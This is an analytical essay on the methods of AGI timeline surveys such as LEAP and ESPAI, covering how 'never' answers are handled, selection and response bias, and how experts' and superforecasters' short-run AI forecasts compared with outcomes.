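Survey organisers have to decide how to count respondents who think AGI may never arrive. Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their medians. Each omission moved the median half a place earlier in the ordered list of answers, so a few omissions make little difference to the 50% year. Leaving out "never" affects the 90% year more. A respondent who sees a 15% chance that machines will never reach the milestone can name a year for 10% and 50%, but would have to answer "never" for 90%. With those answers left out, the 90% years come only from people who are nearly sure that machines will reach it.

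Hyperion's average of 87 years covered only experts who believed in AGI, and it could change far more if nonbelievers were counted as answering "never". Suppose Hyperion had asked ten experts and six were believers. The median of all ten would be halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, which are the believers' two longest waits, and one of Hyperion's believers said 150 years. If only four were believers, the median would be "never". Hyperion didn't publish the numbers of believers and nonbelievers, so its 87 years is compatible with either result.

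Curve fitting can also remove a respondent's doubt that a milestone will ever be reached, because a gamma curve always climbs to 100% eventually, as *Forecasting AI Progress* acknowledges. The invented forecaster, who gives AGI only an 80% chance by 2100, might put most of the remaining 20% on "never". A fitted curve would assign it to later centuries instead. This hardly affects a median in the 2040s, but the years that surveys report for a 90% chance depend a good deal on the shape of the curve.

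LEAP handles doubt more openly, with one question about whether AGI will arrive before 2100 and another about when, assuming it does. The cost is that the published year is easy to misread. The 2050 that the Forecasting Research Institute reports for experts is conditional on arrival before 2100, to which they gave only an 80% chance. If q is the chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and G(t) is the chance that it arrives by year t given that it arrives before 2100, then the ordinary forecast curve is

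F(t) = q × G(t)

The unconditional median is the year when G(t) reaches 0.5/q. With q at 0.8, a straight line between the experts' 50% point in 2050 and their 75% point in 2065 gives about 2057. The line probably errs a little on the late side, because forecast curves tend to flatten as they rise. The size of the correction depends heavily on q:

| Chance of AGI before 2100 | Point needed on the conditional curve | Unconditional median |
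|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2050 |
| 90% | 56% | 2053 |
| 80% | 62.5% | 2057 |
| 70% | 71% | 2063 |
| 50% | 100% | 2100 |

Two panels could therefore both announce 2050 and be half a century apart. Below 50% there is no unconditional median this century at all.

Even 2057 is approximate, because it combines medians from two questions. In a hypothetical panel of three, Ann is certain that AGI will arrive before 2100 and has a median of 2070. Ben gives it an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2035, and Cath gives it 40%, with a conditional median of 2050. The panel's published medians would be 80% and 2050, exactly as in LEAP. But Ben's unconditional median is around 2040, Ann's is 2070 and Cath has none before 2100, so the panel's unconditional median is Ann's 2070. The institute could avoid the problem by calculating each panellist's unconditional curve before combining them.

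### Questions that a panel will judge

In LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, the institute described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. It asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute first reported these answers as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

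A predicted share of votes isn't a probability. As Bouchard pointed out, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. In this case the two numbers can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a probability p. She expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a share b to choose it even if it isn't. Her average expectation for the vote is

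s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

The institute scores the answers by squared error, which rewards forecasters for giving this average. An answer of 23% could then come from very different beliefs:

| Would choose "rapid" if progress is rapid (a) | Would choose it if progress isn't rapid (b) | Chance of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
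| 90% | 20% | 4% |

Only a forecaster who expects the panel to be unanimous and correct would give the same number for both questions. Most panellists probably didn't make this calculation, and many may have answered the question they expected to see. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, notes that the item is three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and doesn't repeat the question at the end. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The 23% may therefore mix vote shares with probabilities, and no formula can separate them.

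By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected its report, which now says that "the average expert thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" progress was rapid. It defended the format, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true and that nobody could score the forecasts without a judge. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also argued that a panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still make a useful forecast of what the others will say. titotal accepted the need for some questions that can be scored, but proposed also asking for the plain probability of rapid progress. That would have required one more answer from the panellists and told readers what they most wanted to know. The item was one of 18 in the report, and the institute maintains that its main findings don't depend on it.

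Bouchard also objected that none of the scenarios describes stagnation. Even in the slow one, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Panellists may therefore have taken considerable progress as the starting point and adjusted from there. The LEAP author replied that "best matching" lets a sceptic choose the slow scenario, and that some people thought it had already come true. Everyone saw the same scenarios, so the panel's answers can't show whether the scenarios pulled them upwards. Testing this would require randomly assigning half the panel to read a set that included stagnation.

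The AGI question in Wave 8, from spring 2026, also depends on the panel's judgement. The institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists. This time the answer is a true probability, but it is the probability that panellists will agree, which could happen before or after AGI arrives. A panellist who expects AGI in 2045 and thinks her colleagues will argue about it for five years should answer 2050. The argument might well be long, since the institute's summary defines the milestone in two ways. The main text requires a system to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile, while a footnote refers to "the top human performance".

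The choice of panellists therefore affects both the forecast and the verdict on whether AGI has arrived. Suppose 45 members of a 100-person panel would accept a certain system as AGI and 55 would not. If the institute replaced ten of the sceptics with enthusiasts, a majority of 55 would accept it, even though the system had not changed. The new members would probably also have made the panel's median forecast earlier, so the forecast and the verdict would move together and the panel could look accurate either way. The institute plans to run LEAP only through 2028, so anyone forecasting a majority in 2050 must also guess who would be on the panel by then. The institute's question about eight-hour software tasks avoids these problems because it is settled by METR's benchmark.

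## Who is recruited and who answers

Before a forecast counts towards a survey's published median, the forecaster has chosen a field, an organiser has put her on a list, and she has decided to reply. Each step can favour people who expect AGI early, and careful question wording can't undo that. Nobody can randomly assign people to careers in AI the way a survey organiser can randomly assign question wordings.

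### Who enters the field

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that AI researchers probably expect human-level AI too soon. A person's timeline depends partly on what she knows about AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism or how she reads the history of technology. People who start out optimistic about AI are more likely to work in the field, and those who think human-level AI is within reach are more likely to specialise in AGI. Experts' forecasts should therefore be earlier than those of people picked at random and then taught everything the experts know.

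No such group exists, so the argument is hard to test. The general public is a poor substitute because most respondents to the 2018 survey of Americans had never studied AI. Their answers are therefore weak evidence against the argument, even though they gave much earlier dates than published researchers and the argument seems to predict later ones.

An invented example shows how little selection it takes to move a date. Imagine a country where everyone has learned about AI and the middle answer is 40 years. Answers have a standard deviation of 0.4 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so about two-thirds of them fall between 16 and 100 years. The AI field takes the top 10% of people on some trait, say enthusiasm for computers, which has a correlation of 0.3 with expecting AGI early. The average person in the top tenth of a bell curve is about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the researchers'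 answers shift by

1.75 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.21

on the logarithmic scale. Their typical answer is then 40 × 10^(−0.21), or about 25 years. Nobody in this country chose a career because of a timeline, and the researchers know no more than anyone else, but their forecast is 15 years earlier.

The result depends mostly on the correlation, which nobody has measured:

| Correlation between the trait and early dates | Field takes the top 10% | Field takes the top 1% |
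|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34 years | 31 years |
| 0.3 | 25 years | 19 years |
| 0.5 | 18 years | 12 years |

The field would still look diverse after this selection. If the correlation is 0.3 and the top 10% become researchers, their answers are only about 4% less spread out than the whole country's, and nearly three in ten of them give a date later than the country's median. So the wide disagreement among real AI researchers doesn't show that their field is free of selection.

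AI Impacts compared groups of forecasters using public predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The median AGI researcher predicted AGI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI researchers predicted it several decades earlier than people in neither field, though the samples for that comparison were small and ambiguous. AI Impacts treats these gaps as rough upper limits on the selection bias.

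It also points out that a concentration of optimists in one group distorts the overall picture only if surveys question that group more often than others. Of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those targeted AGI researchers specifically.

The MIRI collection is weak evidence for a bias of decades. Its statements since 2000 include only 13 from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers. The collection also comes largely from a few groups of people. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2015) studied a set of forecasts drawn largely from the same collection and found that three groups accounted for about 70% of them: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

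The upper limit is also unreliable, because it assumes that expertise doesn't push researchers towards later dates. It might, since they know which problems are hard. Among the Americans surveyed in 2018, those with computing or engineering degrees gave somewhat later dates than the rest. If knowledge delays a forecast by ten years and selection advances it by thirty, surveys would show a gap of only twenty. Sarma and colleagues still cited the AI Impacts page in 2026 as a reason to think surveys may overrepresent optimists. That reasoning holds up, but the estimate that selection shifts forecasts by decades needs better data.

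### Optimism or evidence

People may also enter AI because they saw the evidence sooner. Someone who noticed early how quickly neural networks were improving would have shortened her timeline and had a good reason to change careers. If that explains the correlation in the invented country, the researchers' 25 years is a better estimate than everyone else's 40. AI Impacts accepts that it can't rule out expertise as an explanation. It also can't rule out wishful thinking or the planning fallacy, which is people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take.

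To separate these explanations, researchers would have to question people before they choose a career, and nobody seems to have run such a study. They could ask several thousand first-year students when they expect AGI and unrelated technologies such as fusion power, then see who goes into AI. If the future AI researchers had also expected fusion sooner than their classmates did, general optimism would be the more likely cause. The students could also make forecasts about AI for the next two or three years. Those who had seen real evidence should forecast more accurately than their classmates, while those who were merely optimistic should tend to predict advances too early.

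In the 2023 ESPAI survey, Grace and colleagues found that time spent in the field had no significant effect on forecasts for HLMI. If working on AI made researchers more optimistic, veterans should have given earlier dates than newcomers. The result suggests that researchers mostly form their views before they enter the field, though the comparison included only about 200 people and none who had left the field in disappointment.

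The three explanations are just as hard to separate inside AI companies. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at Anthropic, which published the study, with American adults. In the study, 91% of staff and 39% of adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

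Some of that gap may come from experience with AI. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of Anthropic staff reported that a task took a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of American adults. Employees who have seen such speedups have evidence that most people lack, although their work may simply suit AI better. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This counts slightly against the idea that Anthropic attracts people with a taste for dramatic predictions, because the two groups reasoned similarly about the effects of AI even though they disagreed about what it will be able to do.

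### Who gets on the list

An organiser can build a list from a public rule, such as everyone who published at certain conferences or the hundred most cited authors. Critics can check such a list, and the organiser can't quietly leave out people with inconvenient opinions. Lists built from attendance, invitations or referrals are easier to compile, but they inherit the interests of whoever planned the event or knew whom to ask. (LEAP's recruitment combines the two methods.)

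The survey at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on AGI, shows how recruiting at a conference can shape a sample. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, Baum and colleagues questioned 21 attendees. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, eight worked at research organisations or companies, and two were a nonprofit administrator and a patent attorney. All but four were actively doing AI research, so by most standards they were experts.

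They had also travelled to a meeting devoted to building AGI, and AI Impacts considers them "probably highly selected for being optimistic" about its timing. Their median dates for an AI that could pass a Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The milestone was loosely defined. When some participants asked which version of the test was meant, the organisers encouraged them to think of an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might use tricks to pass a five-minute one.

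If the 21 people had been a random sample of all AGI researchers, the true median could still plausibly have been anywhere between their sixth and sixteenth answers when ranked. Surveying more attendees would have narrowed that range, but the sample would still have included only people who chose to go to the conference.

Muehlhauser reviewed the surveys available in 2015 and found three common faults. In some, most participants weren't AI scientists. In others, most were researchers or enthusiasts focused on human-level AI. The rest had no objective rule for choosing people, such as a survey of "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". Only the list of the 100 most cited living AI authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll avoided all three faults.

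Most of those authors didn't reply to the poll. Müller and Bostrom later persuaded two of them to answer, and both gave earlier dates than the group's median. Muehlhauser considered this weak evidence against a bias towards optimists. He wanted the poll repeated every three to five years, with perhaps the top 300 authors and a harder push for replies.

Selection rules also bias the sample. ESPAI's rule selects people who publish, so it misses engineers at AI companies who do their best work in secret. Selecting by citation count favours older researchers, who may have made their names with methods the field has since abandoned. The advantage of a rule is that readers can see its bias and allow for it.

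The sample of individual predictions also depends on who chooses to publish one. A researcher who expects AGI in 2090 has little reason to write an essay about it. Muehlhauser quotes Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, as seeing a bias "from shorter predictions being more published".

### Who replies

In 2023, Grace and colleagues had 18,459 working addresses. They report that 3,270 people opened the survey, 2,778 answered at least one question and 2,650 finished. The response rate was 15%, compared with 17% in 2022. Both rates are ordinary for this kind of survey. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but put the expected rate at about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

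Critics thought the 15% response rate was too low. One online commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, AI Impacts' summary of the results, estimated that the organisers had paid respondents about $138,000, and suggested instead inviting a random 4,000 researchers and offering each perhaps $100. That would cost less unless more than about 35% replied. At 35%, it would bring in half as many answers and make the sampling error about 1.4 times as large, which would be a small drawback if the answers were more representative.

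Paul Christiano asked the commenter how large the bias might be. The response rate alone can't answer that. If r is the response rate, R the average probability that respondents give for some year, and N the average that non-respondents would have given, then

bias = (1 − r) × (R − N)

Suppose respondents give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and non-respondents would have given it 40%. At a 15% response rate, the published figure is 8.5 percentage points too high. Raising the rate to 35% only reduces the error to 6.5 points if the difference between the groups stays the same. The error depends mostly on that difference, which researchers can't measure without getting answers from people who didn't want to respond.

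Grace and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of response bias by comparing public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. The paper's abstract describes most groups as responding "at similar rates", which understates the gap for people in industry.

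These imbalances probably don't change the average forecast much. Most of the characteristics had no significant association with people's forecasts. The exception was region: people who took their first degrees in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They made up about 39% of the respondents whose region is known. If they had replied at the average rate, they would have made up about 46%, which would make the average forecast less than a year earlier.

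A survey can match its population on every visible characteristic and still overrepresent one opinion. Suppose a survey invites 1,000 researchers in industry and 1,000 in universities, and half of each group expects AGI early while the other half expects it late. If 20% of the early half reply but only 10% of the late half do, each group returns 150 answers. A demographic check would not reveal the problem, because both groups have a 15% response rate. Yet two-thirds of the answers come from people who expect AGI early, compared with half of the population. Reweighting by employer wouldn't help, because the distortion is the same in both groups.

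For the same reason, agreement between surveys is only a partial check. *Forecasting AI Progress* found that researchers contacted for the first time in 2019 held beliefs similar to those of ESPAI's 2016 respondents. This makes it less likely that either result was due to chance, but if sceptics tend to ignore such invitations, both surveys probably underrepresent them.

### Grace's replies to the critics

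Grace answered many of these criticisms in AI Impacts' FAQ in October 2025. Some critics suspected that the survey's links to organisations worried about AI risk had attracted like-minded researchers. Grace replied that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that in 2022 she had tried several combinations of logos and affiliations, including Oxford, MIRI and none at all. They made no systematic difference to response rates, though she describes the test as informal. Even a careful test of response rates could miss a change in respondents' opinions, because a MIRI logo could attract ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptics without changing the rate.

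Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the 2023 survey. Grace argues that money for this work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone. She adds that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on payments that reduce bias and then introduce bias to satisfy a funder. Her argument is reasonable, and the published data and questions are a better safeguard against bias than anyone's motives.

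Her case on drop-outs is strong for 2023, when 95% of those who started the survey finished it, but weaker for 2022, when only 73% did. Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering. They could have seen at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned human extinction.

Grace's best argument comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the risk of human extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as everyone else's, so enthusiasts can't have produced that figure. But Grace uses this check, like most of the FAQ, to defend the survey's answers about risk, and she doesn't report the same comparison for the date of HLMI.

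The survey data limit how much the most interested respondents could have moved the date. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Even if all of them had been certain that it would come by 2047, removing them would lower the merged forecast for that year from 50% to about 46%. The absence of committed objectors could have raised the forecast by about as much. Grace mentions a tiny poll, with 12 replies, which suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had declined because of their opinions. If all of those people gave HLMI no chance by 2047 and the other non-respondents matched the respondents, the true figure would again be about 46%. If the thousands of ordinary researchers who expect AGI early were slightly more likely to respond, that could distort the forecast more than either group.

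The problem may have grown since. The title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents to the 2024 round, and Grace refers to "tens of thousands" of people who didn't reply. If that means at least 20,000, the response rate was about 7% or less.

Grace concedes that some bias is hard to eliminate, and her suggestion resembles the critic's. She would pay some people much more than $50 and see whether their answers differ. If a randomly chosen group offered $500 replied at 40% and gave the same median date, readers could worry much less about the people who don't reply. The team nearly did this in 2023, when it offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. Far more of the paid group replied. The team then extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group, which raised the response rate but spoiled the comparison.

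### Incentives

People also have reasons to give timelines they don't believe. A chief executive who is raising money benefits if investors think AGI is close. Still, 80,000 Hours notes that company leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though somewhat too optimistic. Nobody has measured how much fundraising affects the dates leaders give. A researcher could try by collecting leaders' forecasts anonymously and comparing them with what the same leaders say in interviews.

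Sounding extreme can also damage a person's credibility, which would push stated dates later. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) explained why he had said little about the benefits of powerful AI. As Anthropic's chief executive, he worried about seeming like a propagandist, and he thought a "sci-fi" tone made people take claims about the future less seriously. This is direct testimony that at least one leader had such concerns, but he was writing about benefits rather than dates, and the essay describes those benefits anyway.

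Academics may feel the same pressure. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the field's early optimism had failed so badly. They may have changed their minds or just stopped voicing their views, and the published record would look much the same in either case. He also suspects that people with no real idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because a shorter estimate seems unreasonable and a longer one overconfident.

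An anonymous survey should make an unusual answer less risky to give, and ESPAI promised its invitees anonymity. To measure this effect, the organisers could tell a random half of the respondents that their names would appear beside their forecasts.

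## Forecasts checked against outcomes

AI experts and superforecasters have also predicted test results, revenue and mathematical proofs a few years ahead. Many of those predictions can already be scored, unlike forecasts of AGI in 2030 or 2047. If the experts did better than the superforecasters, that is some reason to prefer the experts' AGI dates.

How good a reason depends on what goes into an AGI date. Put crudely, a forecaster has a view of how fast AI is improving (v) and of how far it still has to go (D), and the expected wait is

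W = D / v

Short-run questions mostly test a forecaster's estimate of how fast AI is advancing. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to advance ten steps a year, but one thinks AGI is 30 steps away and the other thinks it is 300. They will make the same predictions about next year and receive the same score, though one expects AGI in three years and the other in thirty. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* mentions a similar dispute between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who argues for timelines of several decades. A crucial difference between them is how far they trust benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) as a measure of progress towards AGI.

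A group's track record is evidence for its AGI dates only if the groups disagree mainly about the speed of AI progress. Whatever made one group better at judging speed must also keep working over the whole forecast period.

### The resolved questions from 2022

The XPT ended shortly before ChatGPT came out, so its forecasters had little idea of what was coming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers report the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

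| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' shows how strongly each result favours the experts. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply:

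2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

If the four results were independent, someone who had trusted the groups equally should now favour the experts by 65 to 1. They are not independent, because language models improved faster than most people expected, and a model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others. If the four results all reflect that one surprise, the odds are closer to 3 to 1.

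The experts' percentages may also come from very few people. On the Bostrom question, the review reports the domain experts' answer for 2030 as 9%, a figure that came from five AI specialists.

The tournament's climate questions suggest another explanation for the gap, which is that superforecasters may simply expect technology to progress slowly. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Superforecasters were closer on both questions because they had predicted less change, although predicting less change had made them less accurate about language models.

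Across all 38 resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

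### Eighteen months of recent forecasts

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of newer forecasts with events. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd is on the LEAP panel and also scores his own forecasts. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so a finding that most people underestimated progress favors his earlier view, but he reports his own errors in detail.

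Much of the evidence comes from LEAP. Its panel answered questions about FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days, and the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The panel also forecast METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete with 80% success.

| Measure | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
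| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | Similar to experts | 27% | About 40% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | Similar to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | Similar to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 14% | Well under 23% | Well under 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR task length, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
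| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | – | $90 billion | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |

(Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales multiplied up to a full year.)

The panel forecast FrontierMath scores in the summer of 2025, when the best score was 19%. Its error for the end of that year was small. Murphy and colleagues also asked for a range, and the median expert gave a 25% chance to a score above 41%, so the actual score of 40% was within what experts considered ordinary. The forecasts for later dates were much worse. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the best score would exceed a level slightly below 94% by the end of 2030, and AI reached 94% more than four years before then.

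The groups' forecasting errors were larger than the differences between their forecasts. Experts predicted a FrontierMath score for the end of 2027 that was 17 points higher than the public's prediction, but fifteen months before that date, the actual score was already 39 points above the experts' forecast.

The table shows little difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts, though superforecasters were slightly more accurate on task length. The 2022 tournament is still the clearest evidence that superforecasters lag behind experts. The revenue forecast does little to help rank the two groups, because Todd gives no matching figure for AI experts.

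Todd dates his 32% FrontierMath forecast to the end of 2026, but it was probably for 2025. LEAP asked about 2025, 2027 and 2030, and the median expert forecast for 2025 was 31%. Todd calls his forecast more bullish than most, and if it was for 2025, it was one point above the median.

The LiveCodeBench Pro miss looks dramatic, since the median expert had expected only 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed in December 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But a reader's comment under the institute's article points out that the test set had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. If a model has a one-in-three chance of solving each problem, the standard error of its score is

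√(1/3 × 2/3 / 15) = 0.12

or 12 percentage points. The question also resolves to the best score reached on any version of the test, so a lucky run counts and an unlucky one doesn't. Forecasters still underestimated AI, but by less than the scores suggest.

Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also reasoned wrongly about benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecast that adds the same number of points each year will be much too low. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

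### A famous open problem in mathematics

The published AI researchers in the December 2024 round of ESPAI made the least accurate forecast. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, according to Todd.

Fortune (2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026, and that an Anthropic model settled the Jacobian conjecture in July. In September, OpenAI published its AI's computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. The researchers had expected a result like this to take about thirty years, but it came after 21 months.

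Other groups did better, but not by much. In August and September 2025, after AI's Olympiad gold, LEAP asked its experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to. They gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which puts their median around 2037. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Superforecasters therefore came closer on this question than the AI authors surveyed by ESPAI, so Todd's rule that AI experts beat superforecasters depends on which AI experts he means. However, the superforecasters answered later, and their question was easier to satisfy.

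Some of LEAP's low forecasts had little to do with AI. Several panellists pointed out that nobody can win a Millennium Prize until at least two years after publishing a solution, so they thought 2027 was nearly impossible however good AI became. The Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has a similar complication because it requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035.

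The more optimistic LEAP panellists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and gave a timeframe of "a year or year and a half". The sceptics could cite the president of the Clay Institute, which awards the prize, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Hassabis was right about the problem and his forecast was only a few months too early, but OpenAI solved it rather than DeepMind.

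Even people following the subject closely were surprised. In August 2026, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* described the Millennium problems as still out of AI's reach. It also quoted OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who thought more computing power could change that.

Researchers expected some milestones sooner. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that published AI researchers gave several of these at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028.

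### What forecasters got right

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. This is a success, particularly for those who expect full automation to come late because adoption will be slow. But it can't help rank the groups, because nearly everyone gave the same answer.

Forecasters underestimated how much AI would be used at work, but they may have overestimated how fast its use would grow. Todd reports that most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. LEAP had told its panellists that the starting level was 2%, which researchers later revised to 4.1%. Forecasters therefore expected AI use to double, but if Todd's outcome comes from the revised series, it grew by only about 40%.

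A group of enthusiasts did quite well on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals it had reached through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI, as ESPAI defines it, by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
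|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; the human baseline is 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software fixes) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

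The enthusiasts' FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect, and better than the one LEAP's experts made about half a year later. But the enthusiasts had seen OpenAI's claim that its o3 model scored 24%, while LEAP gave its panellists a baseline of 19%. The survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion lowered the enthusiasts' revenue forecast. Even tripling a corrected figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

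### Were company leaders only slightly early?

Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, readers should assume it will take six to eighteen. Company leaders look less reliable in AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades prominent public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions, and only the prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. Three of the four failed predictions came from company leaders. Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

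Both assessments could be fair. The site chooses the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, and five is a very small sample. It also marks a prediction as a failure whether it comes true a few months late or never, while Todd cares how late it is.

The same proportional delay matters much more over several years than over six months. If leaders' longer predictions can also take up to three times as long as they say, the two to five years they were giving for AGI in January 2025 would mean anything from 2027 to 2040. The short-run record doesn't show whether the same ratio applies to longer forecasts, and the ratio could be higher.

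OpenAI and Anthropic were too cautious in forecasting their own revenue. The Information reported that they had projected a combined $85 billion for 2027, and called this optimistic. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that their annualised revenue had reached $105 billion by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. If revenue stayed at that level, they would still beat the projection. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI had reportedly budgeted for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026 and Anthropic for 4 times or less, while their combined revenue had already grown 3.5 times by August. A company that overestimates its revenue may run out of money, so a budget is probably a more careful forecast than one given in an interview. These figures also count against the idea that leaders exaggerate everything about AI to please investors.

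### From short-run accuracy to AGI dates

Scoring forecasts before their deadline makes forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress more often than they do. A forecast of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 is too low as soon as a model scores 80%, but nobody can call a forecast of 99% too high until 2030 is over. Todd admits that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high, but it couldn't be counted as a miss when he wrote.

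The questions that resolve early also tend to concern things that change quickly. Benchmarks exist for skills that AI companies are trying to improve, and a new score can appear every few weeks. Adoption takes longer to measure, and LEAP's experts and superforecasters differed most on it. For 2027, experts expected self-driving vehicles to provide 7% of US ride-hailing trips, the public expected 5% and superforecasters 2%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because companies have to deal with each city and its regulations in turn. If he is right, superforecasters could do better on the next batch of questions than on the last.

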